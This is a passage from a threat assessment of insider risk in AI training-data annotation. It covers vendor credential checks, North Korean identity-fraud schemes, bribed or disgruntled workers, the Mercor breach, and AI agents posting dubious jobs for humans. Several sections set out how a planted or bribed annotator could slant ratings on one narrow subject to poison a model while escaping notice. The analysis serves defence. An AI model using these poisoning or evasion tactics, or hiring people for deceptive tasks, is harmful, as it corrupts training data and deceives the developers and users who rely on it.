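An invented career is much harder to pass off when the vendor checks official registers. Denison (2026), in *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare*, says Prolific checks clinicians against registers such as the UK General Medical Council's, and that fewer than one in seven applicants reach this stage. This is the company's own account, but the method is sound for anyone who claims to be a doctor. An impostor using a real doctor's name could still pass, unless the vendor also confirms that the register entry belongs to the person who passed the identity check.

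It can be difficult to find out whether a vendor has confirmed a degree. Mercor's guide to background checks lists criminal records, sanctions lists, professional disciplinary databases, litigation and watchlists, but not degrees or past jobs. Elsewhere, Mercor says the check covers employment and education history. The difference matters because a search for disciplinary action against a fake lawyer would find nothing and look like a pass. A cleared check also stays valid for five years, and Mercor reuses it for new projects that need the same type of check.

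An education check can also finish without verifying the school. Checkr's *Education verification*, a help page from a background-check company, says this can happen once a link has expired. If a candidate supplies a high school diploma, Checkr compares it with the history that the same candidate provided and verifies it automatically if they match.

### What a 1% to 2% acceptance rate shows

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but that rate is little evidence of how well it screens out fraud. If the rate covers the more than 30,000 contractors that Mercor hired in 2025, between 1.5 and 3 million people must have applied. The company pays for referrals and advertises widely, so many applicants may have been unsuitable, or qualified for work that Mercor did not need. Attracting more unsuitable applicants would lower the acceptance rate without improving the screening.

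The useful comparison is between dishonest applicants and everyone else:

false share of those accepted = false share of applicants × (acceptance rate of false applicants ÷ overall acceptance rate)

If 1% of applicants are frauds and Mercor accepts them at the same rate as other applicants, 1% of its new annotators will be frauds, whether it accepts one applicant in two or one in a hundred. Frauds who prepare specifically to pass may be accepted more often than other applicants. If they were three times as likely to be accepted, about 3% of new annotators would be frauds.

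An organisation can also put forward several people. If 50 applicants each had an independent 2% chance of being accepted, there would be a 64% chance of at least one getting through. A low acceptance rate therefore makes an attempt more expensive and gives the vendor more chances to notice a pattern, but it doesn't keep out an organisation that is willing to keep trying.

### Whether expert status is worth faking

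Posing as a doctor takes far more preparation than registering for general work, but it may let an attacker supply a larger share of a project's data. Denison describes an eight-month project in which 20 clinicians reviewed medical images and health conversations for a leading AI developer and rewrote some of the chatbot's replies. If they shared the work equally, each supplied 5% of it, whereas one person in a pool of several hundred would normally supply well under 1%.

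Expert work is also harder to review. Prolific approved 465 submissions on that project and rejected none. The 20 carefully chosen clinicians may all have done good work, but a reviewer without medical training could hardly have rejected a slanted interpretation of an image if it was plausible. However, a client can get to know 20 people individually, and someone posing as a clinician would have to keep up the pretense in front of the same colleagues for months.

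Vendor employees may be able to bring people in regardless of the checks. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that a manager on Anthropic's account hired his father and brother as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. One former employee told Gazetteer SF (*New troubles at Mercor*) that the project required doctoral-level computer science and that the father did most of the work. The manager declined to comment, and Mercor says it recovered the money. The father may well have been a competent computer scientist, but assessors should be concerned that one unvetted person could apparently supply most of a project and that the scheme was discovered through the payments rather than the data.

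The experts a vendor advertises may not be the people who do the work, either. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a polemical blog post on casilli.fr, cites an Africa Uncensored investigation that found highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. An assessor should therefore ask about the qualifications of the people who produced a particular delivery.

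### A genuine expert can still be hostile

None of these checks can reveal loyalty. A real chemist working for an adversary would pass every test honestly. According to Forbes, former Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives had worked there under stolen identities, and people inside the company regarded the suspected operatives as some of its best programmers. Better programming tests would therefore not have screened them out.

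This is a strong objection to treating expert screening as a defence against sabotage, but screening still keeps out incompetent impostors, who are probably far more common than saboteurs. Good checks also force an adversary to find someone who really has the knowledge, and in a licensed profession that person has a traceable name and a career to lose. Beyond that point, stricter credential checks mostly exclude honest people with untidy paperwork, and the money would be better spent on examining the work.

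### What to ask a vendor

An assessor should first ask the vendor what share of the annotators on the client's own project have a degree or licence that the issuing institution confirmed directly. The vendor should not count checks that were completed without that confirmation, and it should be able to show how it matched each record to the person who passed the identity check. For fields without a register, the vendor should say what evidence it used instead.

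The next request is for a live follow-up on the annotator's own submitted work. A reviewer who knows the subject picks a recent task and asks why the annotator preferred one answer, or what would have changed their mind. Someone who relied on a chatbot or a stand-in will often struggle to explain the choices, and the reviewer can also compare the annotator's face with the photo on file. At 15 minutes each, this would take five hours for a panel of 20 but 7,500 hours for the 30,000 people who work through Mercor in a week. Vendors could therefore check everyone in a small pool but would have to sample from a large one.

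Finally, the vendor should report how often real experts fail its screening and how often false experts pass. It can estimate the second rate by having people without the expertise attempt the screening with ordinary AI tools. The trial needs to be large, because even if none of *n* false experts pass, their true pass rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 100 attempts, that is 3%. A vendor that accepts 1.5% of all applicants would need about 200 attempts with no passes to show that false experts do no better than applicants overall.

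## Using the North Korean IT worker schemes as a precedent

North Korea has spent years placing workers in foreign companies under false names. They take remote jobs, mostly in software, and hand most of their pay to the North Korean government, which sanctions have cut off from ordinary trade. The United States has prosecuted several of their helpers, and the cases provide names, dates and bank transfers, which is more evidence than anyone has on the trade in annotators' accounts. The schemes show what an organised group can do with borrowed identities and paid accomplices, although annotators do different work under different conditions.

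### How the schemes work

The U.S. Department of Justice's (2025) indictment of Zhenxing Wang and eight other people describes the usual method. A team obtains a real American's personal details, invents a CV and online profiles to suit a particular job, and makes identity documents with the American's name and the worker's photograph. Once hired, the worker asks the employer to send the company laptop to a facilitator's home in the United States. The facilitator keeps the laptop switched on and sets it up so that the worker can control it from abroad, which makes the worker appear to the employer to be in the country. Investigators call a home that holds many of these computers a laptop farm.

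The employer pays wages into an account the group controls, and most of the money then moves through other accounts to China or elsewhere. The employer may also report the income to the tax authority under the name of the American, who knows nothing about the job.

*Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, by the security researchers Flare and IBM X-Force (2026), describes the teams behind these workers, using the workers' own documents and their search and translation records. Recruiters interview candidates, and facilitators review the recordings, manage the false personas and look for jobs. Timesheets record each person's hours to the second and rank them. One person may start a job search under a persona and then hand the persona to a new hire, who rewrites the CV to match their own skills.

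Some of these new hires may not know whom they are working for. In the recordings, a recruiter tells software developers that they will be joining a start-up that has not yet published anything about itself, and that they will use an American identity to look for jobs. The developers seem confused when asked to take an American name. The researchers could not tell whether any of them took the work. If some did, they could honestly deny any connection to North Korea.

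The work is often poor. Workers put their tasks into ChatGPT and translate the answers. Their managers complain or have to walk them through simple problems. The team expects to lose each job eventually and is always applying for the next one.

### The Kejia Wang case

In January 2021, Kejia Wang registered a company called Hopana Tech at his home in New Jersey. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, the manager of an IT company based in North Korea had told him to do so. Hopana Tech claimed to develop software but had no employees. Workers could claim to belong to this American firm, and other companies could pay their wages into an account it provided.

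A few months later, according to prosecutors, another member of the group opened an account with an American background-check service. The group used it to look up more than 700 people and later used at least 39 of their identities. Before applying for a job, the group could therefore see much of what an employer's check would find, and it presumably avoided people whose records would raise questions. Mercor's background check would have the same weakness if the applicant had stolen the identity of someone with a clean record.

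Prosecutors describe four of the jobs in detail.

| Employer | Stolen identity | Period | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online media company, Massachusetts | Wandee C. | April to September 2022 | $58,168 |
| Software firm, California | Thomas H. | January 2023 to May 2024 | $198,850 |
| Semiconductor distributor, Massachusetts | Lan Duc N. | January to November 2023 | $117,643 |
| Defence contractor, California | Lan Duc N. | January to April 2024 | $33,757 |

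The group reused identities. Someone applied to the defence contractor as Lan Duc N. two weeks after the distributor had paid that identity's last wages. The media company dismissed "Wandee C." in September 2022, but a year later another American company was still paying for that person's work. An employee of a money transfer service noticed that this payment had gone to one of Wang's shell companies and asked him about it. Wang replied that Wandee C. was an engineer his company had lent out. The service evidently accepted this, because American companies kept paying into the account until August 2024.

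All four of these workers claimed to live in California, yet each had a laptop sent to Wang's home in New Jersey. Prosecutors list 117 deliveries of laptops and other equipment to that address between June 2022 and June 2024, in dozens of names. Each employer knew only about its own laptop, so it saw only a slightly odd address, which an employee could easily explain.

Wang passed the laptops on to other facilitators and tracked how many each one had, which companies owned them and how much money they brought in. According to the indictment, one of these facilitators was a serving member of the US military with a Secret clearance. An acquaintance already in the scheme had recruited both the service member and the acquaintance's own sibling. A background check on the service member would probably have found nothing wrong.

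The pay for hosting was modest. One set of 22 transfers from Wang, mostly marked as for laptops in California, totaled $18,715 over eleven months. Another set of 19, mostly marked as for laptops in New York, totaled $36,457 over a year. In all, the six American facilitators received about $696,000, roughly 14% of the $5 million the scheme earned.

Much of the rest left the country. One account in the name of Tony WKJ, another of Wang's shell companies, received about $1.64 million from American employers. The group made 58 transfers totaling about $884,000 of this to companies in Dubai and Shenyang, China.

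The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. It cost those companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. In October 2024, investigators searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In April 2026, a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months, and ordered them to forfeit a total of $600,000. One of them had pleaded guilty in September 2025. The other eight defendants were still at large.

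Courts have dealt with similar schemes of different sizes. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Christina Chapman's laptop farm involved 68 stolen identities and more than 300 American companies. Workers in that scheme also tried and failed to get into two government agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who specialised in supplying identities, sold stolen ones that North Korean workers used to get jobs at 40 companies. He received a five-year sentence and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, about twice what all six facilitators in the Wang case earned.

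### How many workers and how much money

Estimates of the size of the North Korean programme vary widely, partly because some of them count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | IT workers sent around the world | US government advisory, 2022 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | workers overseas, apparently in IT | UN Panel of Experts, 2023 | Flare and IBM X-Force |
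| Over 10,000 | active IT workers | Microsoft | KELA |
| Over 100,000 | overseas workers in all trades, including factories and building sites | unnamed 2024 report | Flare and IBM X-Force |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | combined earnings of IT workers | US government advisory, 2022 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years | money reaching the government | FBI | Fortune |
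| About $500 million a year | earnings of workers in all trades | unnamed 2024 report | Flare and IBM X-Force |

The figure of 100,000 is the easiest to misuse, because most of the people it counts may never use a computer at work. Estimates for IT workers alone range from a few thousand to somewhat over 10,000.

The two American revenue estimates do not agree well. Even the FBI's upper figure averages only $200 million a year, the bottom of the range in the 2022 advisory. The FBI may have left out what the workers and their helpers keep, or the advisory's estimate may have been too high. The advisory also said that an individual worker could earn up to $300,000 a year, but that can't be typical. If the total was $200 million, 10,000 workers would average $20,000 each, and 3,000 workers about $67,000. The Wang case also suggests a modest average, since the scheme brought in roughly $50,000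 per company, often over many months.

Employers might see more applicants than there are workers. CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities* describes a team of five people who ran 30 identities, or six each. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* found that every worker it studied kept several personas on different sites. At six each, 3,000 workers could appear as 18,000 applicants, though one small team is a weak basis for this estimate.

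### Borrowing real people's accounts

In the Wang case, the group mostly used Americans' identities without their knowledge. Another approach is to buy accounts. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, found that someone in a network of fake developers was trying to buy verified accounts for the freelance site Upwork in 2021. The network was active from at least that year until March 2026. According to a file on one persona, its account came from a broker, but Group-IB could not confirm the sale.

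More recently, North Korean workers have started to recruit account holders. Heiner, a researcher with the Security Alliance, traces this to early 2024 and describes a standard offer. The recruiter approaches someone on a freelance or social site and proposes that they work together. That person opens an account in their own name, or hands over an existing one, and the North Korean worker finds and does the jobs. The account holder keeps 20% of the pay and passes on the rest, usually in cryptocurrency.

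The files Heiner examined contained many identity documents from Ukraine and the Philippines, and Ukrainian women appeared especially often. Many of the people the recruiters approached seemed to have low incomes. One recruiter also used websites for disabled people, though Heiner did not find that this was a general practice. Some account holders may not have understood whom they were helping. If a platform blocks an account, the recruiter often asks the holder to find a relative who will open another. Two brothers had lent their identities to the same worker.

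Heiner's evidence comes from a limited number of recruiters' files and conversations, so it can't show how common the practice has become. But the repeated scripts and shared instructions suggest that these recruiters followed a common method. Flare and IBM also found workers looking for Westerners who would lend their identities, take drug tests and fill in employment forms. One of these helpers was having second thoughts about signing false legal documents.

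For a data vendor, this is as hard to detect as ordinary account renting. A suspiciously generous offer to an account holder would be a warning, but a low offer doesn't rule out a state behind the account, because North Korean workers offer far less than the half or more that AlgorithmWatch found.

### Work outside software

*Espionage Exposed* (2025), by KELA, a company that tracks cybercrime, describes one North Korean worker's move into architecture and engineering. The worker's files included CVs sorted by profession, proposals for interior and outdoor design work, and a spreadsheet with a full false identity for each American state. Freelance clients, mostly in the United States, had sent the worker job offers, particularly in structural engineering.

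Heiner found a worker who used another person's Upwork account to pose as an architect from Illinois. The worker claimed to follow the state's residential building standards, supplied architectural plans to a construction company and asked for payment to a bank account in a third person's name. Neither report says whether a qualified engineer checked the drawings, and both may describe the same team.

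This is weak evidence that the workers are moving into new professions more generally. But it matters for expert-data platforms, which might pay an annotator to review engineering calculations or write problems about building design. These workers had found clients in a field where mistakes can injure people, and at least one client had accepted the work. A vendor would be unwise to assume that only its programming projects could attract them.

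Software remains the obvious match. Expert platforms pay well for programming, and the former Mercor employees who suspected North Koreans of working there were talking about programmers. They described the suspects as some of the best on the platform, whereas the workers Flare and IBM observed were struggling. Both accounts could be accurate, since a programme with thousands of workers will have strong and weak ones. The Mercor employees may also have suspected the wrong people.

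### No confirmed case on an annotation platform

None of these court papers and threat reports identifies a confirmed North Korean worker on an annotation platform. Flare and IBM name many of the sites where the workers open accounts, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, but none of those they name is a data vendor. The suspicions at Mercor are the closest thing to a public case, but they come from former employees, and neither Mercor nor a court has confirmed them.

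The absence of a known case is only modest evidence that North Korean IT workers stay away from these platforms. Researchers tend to find the workers by following developers' accounts. Group-IB started from an email address that the software company GitLab had exposed, and KELA started from aliases on LinkedIn and the programming site GitHub. This method works well for finding people who pose as programmers, but it would probably miss someone who used a separate persona to rate chatbot answers, because they would have no reason to publish code under that persona.

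Prosecutors have a similar bias because their cases rely on the clear trail left by shipped laptops, forged employment forms and large wage payments. Someone earning a few hundred dollars a week through a borrowed annotator's account would leave much less evidence. A vendor that found such a person might close the account, and its clients might never hear about it.

Workers may also move to wherever the checks are weakest. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* (2025) argues that as the large freelance sites became stricter, North Korean workers turned to smaller ones in the Middle East and North Africa. The report could not corroborate two of its examples, so this is plausible but not well established. If it is right, a vendor with weaker checks than its competitors faces a higher risk than the industry average suggests.

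### What carries over to annotation

Malicious annotators could use borrowed identities in almost the same way as the North Korean IT workers. The Wang group used stolen names and forged documents to pass employers' checks, including a federal form on which new employees declare their right to work. Data vendors ask for many of the same things and hire more quickly. The group's forged documents carried the workers' own photographs, so comparing faces with documents would not have been enough to expose them.

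Malicious annotators could also use facilitators. AlgorithmWatch's reporters met a man who wanted someone in Spain to help him open an Outlier account, which is the same job on a smaller scale. The North Korean cases add evidence that such helpers cost little and recruit friends and relatives, and that one manager can supervise several of them for years. Wang's network lasted from 2021 until late 2024.

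Data vendors stand between annotators and AI developers, which may also help a hidden worker. In an earlier case, the U.S. Department of Justice found that North Korean workers often got into large companies through staffing firms. Flare and IBM describe workers who joined web agencies and then received email accounts and access to internal systems at the agencies' clients. These clients relied on another company's hiring, just as an AI developer relies on a data vendor's.

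The most worrying parallel would be a team running many personas, because a vendor could mistake the team's answers for agreement among independent annotators. AI tools are also making the accounts easier to manage. Okta, which makes login software, found facilitators using these tools to handle messages for dozens of workers and their personas.

These teams are also used to rejection. Flare and IBM found that a worker might bid for between 80 and 1,000 freelance projects in a month and often win only about ten, a success rate of roughly 1% to 13%. Mercor's claimed acceptance rate of 1% to 2% would therefore be familiar to them, though an interview takes more time than a bid.

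### What differs

Flare and IBM conclude that the workers' main aim, by far, is to earn money, though some teams also steal data or demand ransoms. Someone who wants to keep being paid has good reason to do acceptable work. None of these sources documents a worker deliberately doing a job badly to harm a product, as poisoning a dataset would require.

But an operation set up for income can serve another purpose. In the Wang case, someone abroad downloaded files from the defence contractor, which develops equipment that uses AI. The files were clearly marked as controlled military information. The job paid only $33,757 in wages, and the files may have been worth much more to North Korea. The group got in by the same method it used to earn a salary at a media company. These workers have mostly sought income so far, but an assessor shouldn't assume that the same teams could do nothing else.

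Annotators also have less access to computer systems than software engineers do. A software engineer may be able to read source code, customer records and internal messages, and can sometimes change a product directly, while an annotator usually sees one task at a time. Annotators therefore have less to steal, although Project Lily's annotators read real users' conversations and many others see confidential instructions. This makes the precedent more directly applicable to a vendor's own remote engineers than to its annotators. Assessors who ask only about annotators would miss the risk that an engineer with access to the vendor's database might be able to alter thousands of finished items or change which annotators receive which tasks.

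Annotators also tend to work on their own computers, so a hidden worker often does not need a laptop farm. This makes annotation cheaper to infiltrate and removes some of the best evidence, such as company laptops arriving every week at one house in New Jersey, where investigators could seize them. Vendors can recover some of this evidence by comparing payment accounts and devices across all their annotators, which Wang's employers could not do across companies. Monitoring software, which Mercor requires on some projects, may also reveal that someone is controlling the computer remotely.

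Annotation pay is less attractive than a salary but may compare well with freelance income. The worker who posed as Thomas H. earned the equivalent of about $154,000 a year. At DataAnnotation's advertised starting rate of $20 an hour, a full-time annotator would earn about $3,500 a month, or $42,000 a year, if there were always enough tasks. Ten successful freelance bids would bring in $2,000 to $10,000 a month, based on Flare and IBM's figures. A weaker developer who now relies on small projects might well prefer annotation, but a strong one could earn more elsewhere unless an expert platform paid specialist rates.

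A salaried worker can sometimes hold several jobs at once and neglect all of them for a while. Annotators who are paid by the hour or the task earn more from extra accounts only if somebody, or a chatbot, does the extra work. This makes having many personas less profitable, but that would matter much less to an adversary who wanted to influence the data.

North Korean workers also have an unusual need to use other people's identities, because sanctions prevent them from taking these jobs under their own names. An adversary whose citizens can register legally could have qualified people sign up under their own names, without forged documents or facilitators. Checks designed around the North Korean schemes would not catch those people.

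A team that did want to influence training data would lose very little income by doing so, because an annotator is paid the same for a slanted rating as for an honest one and can keep earning for as long as reviewers accept the work. An engineer who sabotages a product, by contrast, is likely to lose the job when somebody finds the damage.

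## Judging the risk that genuine workers are bribed or turn saboteur

An adversary doesn't need a false identity if it can pay somebody who already works on the project. Suppose a chemist has annotated for a vendor for a year under her own name, and a stranger offers her money to favour a certain kind of answer. She would still pass all the vendor's checks if it repeated them after she accepted.

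A genuine worker who takes a bribe or turns saboteur can still pass the platform's checks, because they cover her identity and knowledge. Her loyalties or debts can change in a week, so an assessor has to consider what might turn her. The best evidence on this comes from other industries.

### Money

The case closest to annotation involves Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange that relied on outsourced customer support. Criminals paid several support workers outside the United States to copy customer details from systems they used for work, according to Coinbase's regulatory filing, which Thrunt reproduces. The criminals used the details to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. The breach affected 69,461 people, according to a Maine filing that LexisNexis cites.

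Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, reports allegations from a civil suit against TaskUs, one of the outsourcing companies. The plaintiffs claim that from September 2024 an employee in Indore, India, photographed customer accounts for $200 a picture, sometimes taking 200 in a day, and helped recruit colleagues. A former employee told them that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025. The plaintiffs say it did so because it could not work out who was involved.

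TaskUs rejects these claims and says it found only two employees who had stolen data. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* quotes the company as saying that the two were recruited by a wider criminal campaign that also reached Coinbase's other suppliers. The conflicting accounts leave it unclear whether the bribery involved a couple of people or much of an office.

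White notes that the support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. At $200 each, 25 photographs would have brought in a year's pay. The plaintiffs' higher figures are harder to believe, since 200 photographs would have earned $40,000 in a day, though the buyers may not have paid for every picture.

Coinbase had caught some of the agents before it understood the scheme. Its *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that the company's own monitoring had found people improperly opening their records. Coinbase dismissed those agents as it found them. Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that the company recognised a single campaign only after someone emailed on 11 May 2025 to demand $20 million in Bitcoin. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information, according to its *Protecting Our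 Customers* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that a former agent was arrested in India that December.

Two American criminal cases involve much larger sums. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch in late 2014, and payments followed through a bank account in Lebanon. Abouammo looked up private details of users, including a critic of the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors also accused a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking into more than 6,000 accounts. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia years earlier and has not stood trial.

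In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visitor, tried to bribe a Tesla employee in Nevada to install malware so that his associates could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which contacted the FBI, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following year.

| Target | Sum | What the money was for | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | $200 a photograph, allegedly | Customer records | Monitoring caught individual agents, and a ransom demand connected them |
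| Twitter | $242,000, the amount a judge ordered Abouammo to forfeit | Private details of users | Twitter confronted Alzabarah about his searches in 2015, and the FBI later questioned Abouammo |
| Tesla | $500,000, later raised to $1 million | Installing malware | The employee reported the offer |

### Pressure, grievance and conviction

Someone with power over a worker may not need to bribe them. In 2019 China blocked the video-meeting service Zoom and required it to name an employee who would answer official demands. US prosecutors later charged that employee, Xinjiang Jin, with helping to shut down meetings commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre. They allege that he invented evidence of terrorism and child abuse to get US colleagues to end the meetings. The charges are unproven, and his motives are unclear. But his case resembles malicious annotation more than the thefts do, because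 he allegedly fed false information into other people's decisions.

An annotator who has broken a rule may also be open to blackmail. Mercor's policy of removing anyone it catches using AI probably deters some cheating, but it also gives workers who have cheated a reason to comply with someone who threatens to expose them. A vendor could weaken such threats by promising lighter treatment to anyone who admits a violation while reporting an attempt to bribe or blackmail them.

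A worker with a grievance may act without outside help. Davis Lu, a software developer in Ohio, began sabotaging his employer's systems after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities. His code locked out thousands of users when the company disabled his account in 2019, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2025.

Annotators also have grievances. Futurism reports that contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower rate. Those who went public mostly filed lawsuits or gave interviews. Losing interest seems to be another common response. A contractor who lost a job for using AI on OpenAI's data told Cox of feeling "no joy in the work" and described the chatbot as "a little boost". That contractor may have produced poor data, but did not plan to.

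Political conviction can motivate someone for much longer than anger about a job. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she opposed American policy. She took almost no money beyond some expenses, so watching for unexplained wealth would have been little help. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, but she admitted nothing, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001. An annotator with strong political views could similarly slant answers for years without a payment, an accomplice or a message to trace.

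### The contractor who chose the worst answers

The closest thing to a first-hand account of sabotage by an annotator still comes from Cox's anonymous contractor, who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, sometimes chose at random, and doubted that it mattered among hundreds of raters. The contractor also described feeling guilty about the work at first.

Guilt about the work suggests that the person acted out of conviction, but choosing at random looks more like boredom. Nobody has confirmed the story, and someone talking to a reporter could easily present laziness as resistance. Cox does not report that anyone paid for the bad ratings.

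If an annotator compared 100 pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, choosing at random would get about 50 wrong, which would mostly weaken the data without pushing the model in any direction. Always choosing the worse answer would get all 100 wrong and do more damage per item, but it would also stand out wherever an honest annotator rated the same items.

The contractor's doubt is reasonable for sabotage this unfocused. But a recruited worker with a narrow aim could rate honestly almost all the time and follow the recruiter's instructions on only one subject, where there may be far fewer honest ratings to outweigh the dishonest ones. The effect would depend mainly on the worker's share of the data on that subject.

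### When the favour is a rating

An annotator might accept a smaller bribe than someone asked to photograph bank account details. The person taking the photograph knows that it is theft, whereas an annotator who prefers one plausible answer to another has only given an opinion, and may find it easier to believe that no harm will follow. The legal risk may also seem remote to the annotator.

A bribed annotator would also leave less evidence. Coinbase caught agents because they opened records they had no reason to open, but the annotator opens only the tasks the vendor assigned and submits the kind of judgement it asked for.

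Unlike the Coinbase criminals, who could confirm that a worker had delivered by looking at photographs of customers' accounts, a buyer of ratings cannot see what the annotator submitted. Any effect on the model might appear months later or not at all, so the annotator could take the money and rate honestly. A careful buyer would want proof, such as copies of the tasks, but passing on confidential tasks creates evidence that a vendor can look for.

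Theft is usually discovered eventually because the thief wants to use or sell what was stolen. The Coinbase attackers wrote to the company themselves. An adversary who wanted to influence a model would have good reason to keep quiet, so a vendor would depend more on someone reporting a recruitment attempt, as the Tesla employee did.

That gives vendors some advantage, because one corrupt annotator can usually alter only a small part of a dataset and an adversary may need to approach many. If each person had an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting the offer, an adversary who approached 20 people would have an 88% chance of being reported at least once. Reports could be much rarer if friends recruit friends, as the plaintiffs describe at TaskUs. Annotators also need to know whom to tell and to trust that they won't lose their work for reporting.

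Some annotators, such as those on Project Lily, also see users' conversations that may be worth stealing. Bribing them to copy those conversations would closely resemble the Coinbase case, and an assessor should treat this as a separate risk from poisoned data.

### Finding people to approach

A recruiter must find annotators who work on the right client's data. Many professionals list their employers and skills on public profiles, and annotators compare vendors on Reddit and Facebook. Confidentiality rules may keep the client's name out of these profiles and posts, but a vendor's name, an area of expertise and a date can narrow the search.

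Journalists have shown that a stranger can reach people on a named client's projects. Cox's article openly invites people who review prompts for OpenAI, Anthropic or other AI companies to contact him. He spoke to three OpenAI contractors who were forbidden to talk to the press. These interviews suggest that confidentiality clauses do little to keep outsiders away, though talking to a reporter about working conditions is very different from taking a bribe.

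A planted worker could reach other workers more easily. Contractors on OpenAI's projects ask one another for advice in shared Slack channels, and the channel that Katya joined at Mercor had several hundred members. A plant in such a channel could learn who works on the project, who reviews it and who is unhappy. A vendor could reduce this risk by using smaller channels or hiding full names, but that would also make it harder for honest workers to help one another.

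### The Mercor breach

Stolen records could save a recruiter much of this effort. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, free software that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers removed the code within hours of its discovery. But people download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

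Mercor told annotators in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. The published version of the letter has a blank where each person's stolen data would be listed. On 25 June, after its investigation, Mercor (2026) announced that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said it had found no evidence of fraudulent use and that no employee data was affected.

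Much of what people repeat about the breach comes from the hackers or from lawsuits. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* gives one plaintiff's estimate of the number of victims. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, lists the files described in another complaint. Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

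| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder downloaded annotators' personal data | Mercor | Confirmed |
| A "very limited subset" of annotators had sensitive data affected | Mercor | The company's finding, without a number |
| More than 40,000 people affected | A plaintiff | Allegation |
| Up to four terabytes taken, including source code and databases | Lapsus$ | The gang's claim, which Mercor has not confirmed |
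| About 211 GB of candidate records, 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents, and 939 GB of source code and internal data | Plaintiffs, citing public reports | Allegation |
| Facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers taken | Plaintiffs | Allegation |

The plaintiffs' list adds up to about 4.15 terabytes, almost exactly what Lapsus$ claimed. The list may therefore come from the hackers' description, in which case it isn't independent support for their claim.

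Mercor's wording is also vague. The plaintiff's figure of 40,000 people would be only 0.8% of five million, which a company might fairly call a very limited subset. But about 30,000 people work through Mercor in a given week, so a group of 40,000 could include everyone currently active. A client should ask how many annotators on its own projects received the June letter.

Some of the lawsuits concern Mercor's ordinary practices as well as the breach. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* summarises claims that the company gave partners the data it had collected on contractors, including interview recordings and computer-monitoring results. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

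The effect on Mercor's clients is disputed too. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Mercor later said that customers were affected very little because many of them use their own platforms, and that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship. Mercor may not have counted Meta among those labs, or one of the accounts may be out of date.

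No public report links the breach to an attempt to recruit annotators. If the plaintiffs are right about what the breach exposed, the identity documents and interview recordings would mostly help impostors. CVs and contact details would be more useful to a recruiter, especially alongside messages showing who worked on which project. Mercor offered the people affected two years of credit monitoring, which may detect fraudulent loans but would not detect attempts to bribe them to slant their ratings.

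### Hiring by someone the worker never sees

A recruited worker may not know who is paying. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied RentAHuman.ai, a website that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people. Of the 303 job postings visible on 20 February, 99 had come through channels designed for software. People can use those channels too, so not all 99 necessarily came from AI agents. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, so applicants could not rely on the label to tell who was hiring.

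The typical posting offered $25 per worker. One offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to stand in for somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings, and required "discretion". A related posting drew 72 applications. Another posting offered $12 to $15 to create email and phone accounts and drew 87 applications. Evidently some people will apply for dubious work from an employer they can't identify.

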